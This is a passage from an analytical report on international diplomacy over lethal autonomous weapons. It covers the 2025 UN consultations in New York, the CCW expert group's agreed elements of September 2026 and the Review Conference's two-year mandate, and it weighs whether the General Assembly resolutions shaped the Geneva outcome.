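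Human rights came up throughout the consultations. Algeria said that autonomous weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life", as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports, and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Speakers also discussed the weapons' possible use by police forces and border guards outside war, and their spread to armed groups. *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* (Acheson, 2025), a campaigner's account, also describes a dispute about bias. The UN's disarmament research institute suggested larger and more inclusive datasets, but Acheson objected that this would give armies and police forces even more data about people who had not consented.

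At least two dozen of the states present were outside the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Among them, Kiribati spoke in three sessions, and Egypt, Indonesia and Iran also spoke. Not every state that attended spoke. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) includes 39 states, and Australia read out a joint statement that represented another 16.

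The major military powers said little. China, India, Israel and the United States each spoke once, in the discussion after the chair's briefing. Russia spoke there and in the legal session. The United Kingdom, France and Japan did not speak individually but joined the Australian statement. None of these eight states, whose agreement would matter most, took the floor in the sessions on the new topics of humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, whereas Austria spoke in every one.

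### How participants judged the meeting

Campaigners took the turnout as proof that all states need to be included in the talks. In *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, the Stop Killer Robots coalition called for another meeting in New York and a resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. Some governments were also impatient. Egypt asked whether diplomats were chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate, and Brazil complained that states were behaving as if they had a veto over substance and even agendas.

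The 21 states behind the Australian statement thought the meeting should inform other UN members about the Geneva talks and encourage them to join the CCW. They warned that a process outside the Group would take them "backwards rather than forwards" (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States also objected to a parallel track, according to Acheson. Bulgaria, one of the 21, nevertheless wanted new rules. It had co-sponsored resolution 78/241 and had asked for a new CCW protocol in its 2024 reply.

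The complaint about duplication is weak, since much of the discussion covered subjects that the Geneva talks had largely left aside. The campaigners' claim about seats is stronger, although states outside the CCW can attend the Group as observers. Observers have no part in its decisions, and some of these states have no mission in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues report that most states still preferred the CCW for the time being and saw New York as a complement to it. That preference is hard to reconcile with Acheson's conclusion that the meeting should lead straight to treaty negotiations.

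The meeting produced no agreement, as the sceptics said, and it had no power to negotiate one. There also appears to be no official written summary. The meeting page from UNODA (2025) has no summary or outcome document, though it has a UN official's closing remarks and statements from only seven governments, including Austria, Germany and Iran. It has no text from China, India, Russia or the United States.

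## What the Geneva talks did next, and how much the resolutions explain

In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons. In November the CCW's Review Conference gave the Group two more years to turn them into an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding. This outcome goes further than what the Group achieved in 2021 or 2022, though most CCW parties wanted more. The Assembly's resolutions may have helped a little, but most of the steps that led to this outcome began in Geneva.

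### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

At their annual meeting on 15–17 November 2023, the CCW parties gave the Group the task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft possible rules without deciding whether they would go into a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The Group would meet for ten days a year and report to the Review Conference in 2026, but "preferably" finish before the end of 2025. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025), from the parties' meeting two years later, reproduces the wording of the task.

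This wording let governments that opposed a treaty work on a text alongside governments that wanted one. It also put off their main disagreement.

The Group's chair, In den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals, and delegations worked on it for two and a half years. He later said that working on a shared draft had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions.

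The Group missed its 2025 target, and the treaty's parties were struggling with routine business too. In September 2025 three regional groups said they could not find anyone to chair the parties' annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and have no general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. The parties still scheduled the Group's last ten days of talks and the Review Conference.

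### Growing support for negotiations

At the Group's session in September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states. They called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin them within the CCW. By November, 44 states had signed a working paper with the same message. The signatories included France, Germany and Italy, none of which sponsored the Assembly's resolution that autumn. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.

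The number reached 76 by 4 September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research. Those states included 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. Most of the growth came in March 2026, when 26 states expressed support for the first time, some of them probably through a joint statement by the African parties. All 76 endorsed versions of the text from before the Group's final week of talks, when a few delegations secured substantial changes.

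### What the experts agreed

In den Bosch opened the last session on 31 August by reminding delegations that their task was to agree on elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Four days later he summarised it for the committee preparing the Review Conference. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his account of the main provisions:

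- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems
- an affirmation that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life cycle, which depend on people being able to understand its use and anticipated effects
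- measures on responsibility and accountability

The characterisation was probably the biggest advance. The American delegate said agreement on one had "long eluded us". The chair presented it as a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW", so it does not commit UN members outside that treaty, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition.

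The resulting text was weaker. On 3 September the chair explained that he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which they associated with treaties. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. His explanation is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. The dispute over wording was one practical problem with drafting rules without knowing what kind of document they were for.

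More changes followed, and Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been in every earlier version. Brazil may have overstated this, since Reaching Critical Will reported complaints early in 2026 that the draft at that time lacked such language. Brazil also said that the final text did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

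Delegations disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said it had, while Cuba listed it among the losses. Brazil said the language on prohibitions had become weaker, which may explain why the two sides read the same text so differently.

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the Group's future work. It did not recommend negotiations.

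### The Review Conference

In September, governments were already divided over the Group's next mandate. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa wanted negotiations. Panama doubted the value of continuing the Group just to repeat old discussions, and proposed limiting it to five days of meetings if its mandate stayed much the same. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. India wanted more time for deliberation, including exchanges on how states were applying the agreed elements at home. The United States said that developing an instrument would almost certainly take a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year, and suggested legal and technical subgroups.

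When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used a similar tactic two years earlier. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' 2024 meeting only if observers were restricted, so the parties met informally.

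Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At the conference, Peru proposed a two-year path to a binding protocol, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding text. Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave open whether the result would be legally binding.

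The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the Group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and postponed the decision on its legal nature. This decision combined Peru's timetable with the approach of the three European governments. According to the legal news site Jurist, which links to the conference's draft final document, the Group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. Its 2027 sessions are in March and August–September.

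Moving from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument is progress. But the consensus rule still applies, so one government can block the text in 2028 or insist that it be nonbinding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. A diplomat who took part gave AFP what seems a fair description of the mandate: the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility" (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

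### Did the resolutions make a difference?

The Geneva talks later produced something close to what the Assembly had requested. The Assembly had urged the Group to finish its work, and then asked the CCW parties to complete the elements with a view to negotiations. The Group completed them, and the parties then gave it a mandate to work on an instrument.

The order of events makes this match less impressive. The end-2025 target came from the CCW parties' own mandate of November 2023, a year before the Assembly repeated it. The 42 states said they were ready for negotiations in September 2025, two months before the First Committee voted on the text that became resolution 80/57. In both cases the Assembly backed an idea that already had support in Geneva.

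It is harder to tell whether the first resolution influenced the CCW's 2023 mandate. The CCW parties agreed on the mandate five weeks before the plenary adopted resolution 78/241, but about two weeks after the First Committee had approved the draft. Delegates in Geneva therefore knew that the Assembly was about to take up the subject, and some governments may have accepted a more ambitious mandate to show that the CCW still worked. I'd want testimony from negotiators before putting much weight on this explanation.

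The possibility of a rival forum is the best argument that the resolutions influenced the Geneva talks. In 2023 an opponent of the first resolution told the First Committee that the Group was "the only and best forum" for the subject, according to the United Nations record. Governments that take this view need results from Geneva to support it. In September 2026 the American delegate said that the CCW framework "has just shown that it can deliver", and India, South Korea and the United Kingdom also treated the report as evidence of the treaty's value. These statements fit the idea that competition from New York encouraged compromise, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that governments which prefer the CCW were pleased to see it produce something.

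There is little sign that the discussions in New York influenced the content of the Geneva talks. Ethics and the spread of these weapons were both prominent in the 2025 consultations. But Cuba and Panama said that ethical considerations were missing from the Group's final report, and Armenia regretted that the draft of 3 September did not cover transfers of these weapons or the risk of their diversion.

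The consultations may have brought in a few new participants. Kiribati, which was outside the CCW when it spoke in New York, was one of the 44 states that backed the Geneva working paper six months later. But Kiribati is only one small state, and it may have backed the paper for other reasons.

The resolutions also failed to persuade the main opponents. AFP names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules at the Review Conference, and all three had voted against resolution 80/57. Russia told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, nearly the same position as in its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General. The United States still joined the consensus on the Group's report in 2026, so its votes in New York did not reliably predict what it would accept in Geneva.

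The progress in Geneva has plausible causes other than the resolutions. The Group had a three-year mandate, 30 days of formal meetings and a single draft to work on, and it could leave the question of a treaty until later. The resolutions probably kept up the pressure and made another failure more embarrassing, but it is much harder to identify a provision, or a change in a major power's position, that depended on them.

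### Why 163 votes did not produce a treaty mandate

The 163 votes for the Assembly's fourth text in October 2026 make the result in Geneva look strange. But the published counts measure different things:

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | The 2026 Assembly text, in the First Committee |
| 130 | A binding instrument in general, at any time since campaigners began monitoring |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, by the middle of the Review Conference |
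| 76 | Negotiations based on the Group's draft elements, by September 2026 |

Differences in membership explain part of the gap between 163 and 98. The CCW has 128 parties, but two of them, the Holy See and Palestine, are not UN members and cannot vote in the Assembly. At least 37 of the 163 votes therefore came from states outside the CCW, which have no part in its decisions.

The rest of the explanation is mostly what governments were supporting when they voted for the resolutions. A government could vote for a resolution in the General Assembly and still oppose a binding protocol in Geneva, as the United Kingdom's joint statement in 2025 made clear.

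Even the count of 98 states may be too high. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* presents them all as supporters in its headline, but Jurist describes the count as including states that were only open to negotiating. AFP gives a similar figure of around 100 countries in favour of binding rules. The total of 130 is higher partly because it covers statements made over many years and in any forum.

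None of these differences decided the outcome, because the CCW does not count votes.

### Geneva or New York

One argument for negotiating through the Assembly is that it can act without consensus. A majority in New York could open negotiations, set a deadline and adopt a treaty, and a few governments could not strip out paragraphs in the final week, as Geneva's consensus rule allows. States outside the CCW would also have an equal say. The Philippines told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons should not be a matter "mainly" for the great military powers. Frustration with the Geneva talks is also growing after more than a decade. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that the new mandate amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

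Singapore made the usual case for the CCW in September. It said many states see binding rules as the "gold standard", but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Korea and India again objected to parallel processes, warning of fragmentation.

The major powers take the Geneva talks more seriously than the New York consultations. Russia and the United States each spoke at least ten times at the Group's session in March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research. Both had said little in New York. But taking part in the drafting gives these governments more chances to weaken the text. And because each CCW party chooses which protocols to join, Russia or the United States could help write a protocol and then not join it.

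The two sides therefore disagree partly about which imperfect result would do more good. A majority treaty could be stronger and might influence states that refuse to join, for example if their allies and suppliers stop cooperating on banned weapons. A CCW text would probably be weaker, but the main military powers would at least have agreed to its wording. The 2026 elements give some support to both sides, because these powers accepted a requirement for control and human judgement, and the text lost much of what Austria and Brazil considered important.

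Many supporters of a treaty still prefer Geneva. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate and cautioned against moving the discussions outside the CCW. Brazil said the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules, but the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed". Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the CCW, which covers amendments and new protocols, as another route.

A move to the Assembly would have a strong coalition only if these governments changed their minds. The campaigners the Associated Press quoted after the Review Conference attacked the delay but did not call for such a move. The new mandate also gives defenders of the CCW an argument for waiting until the end of 2028.
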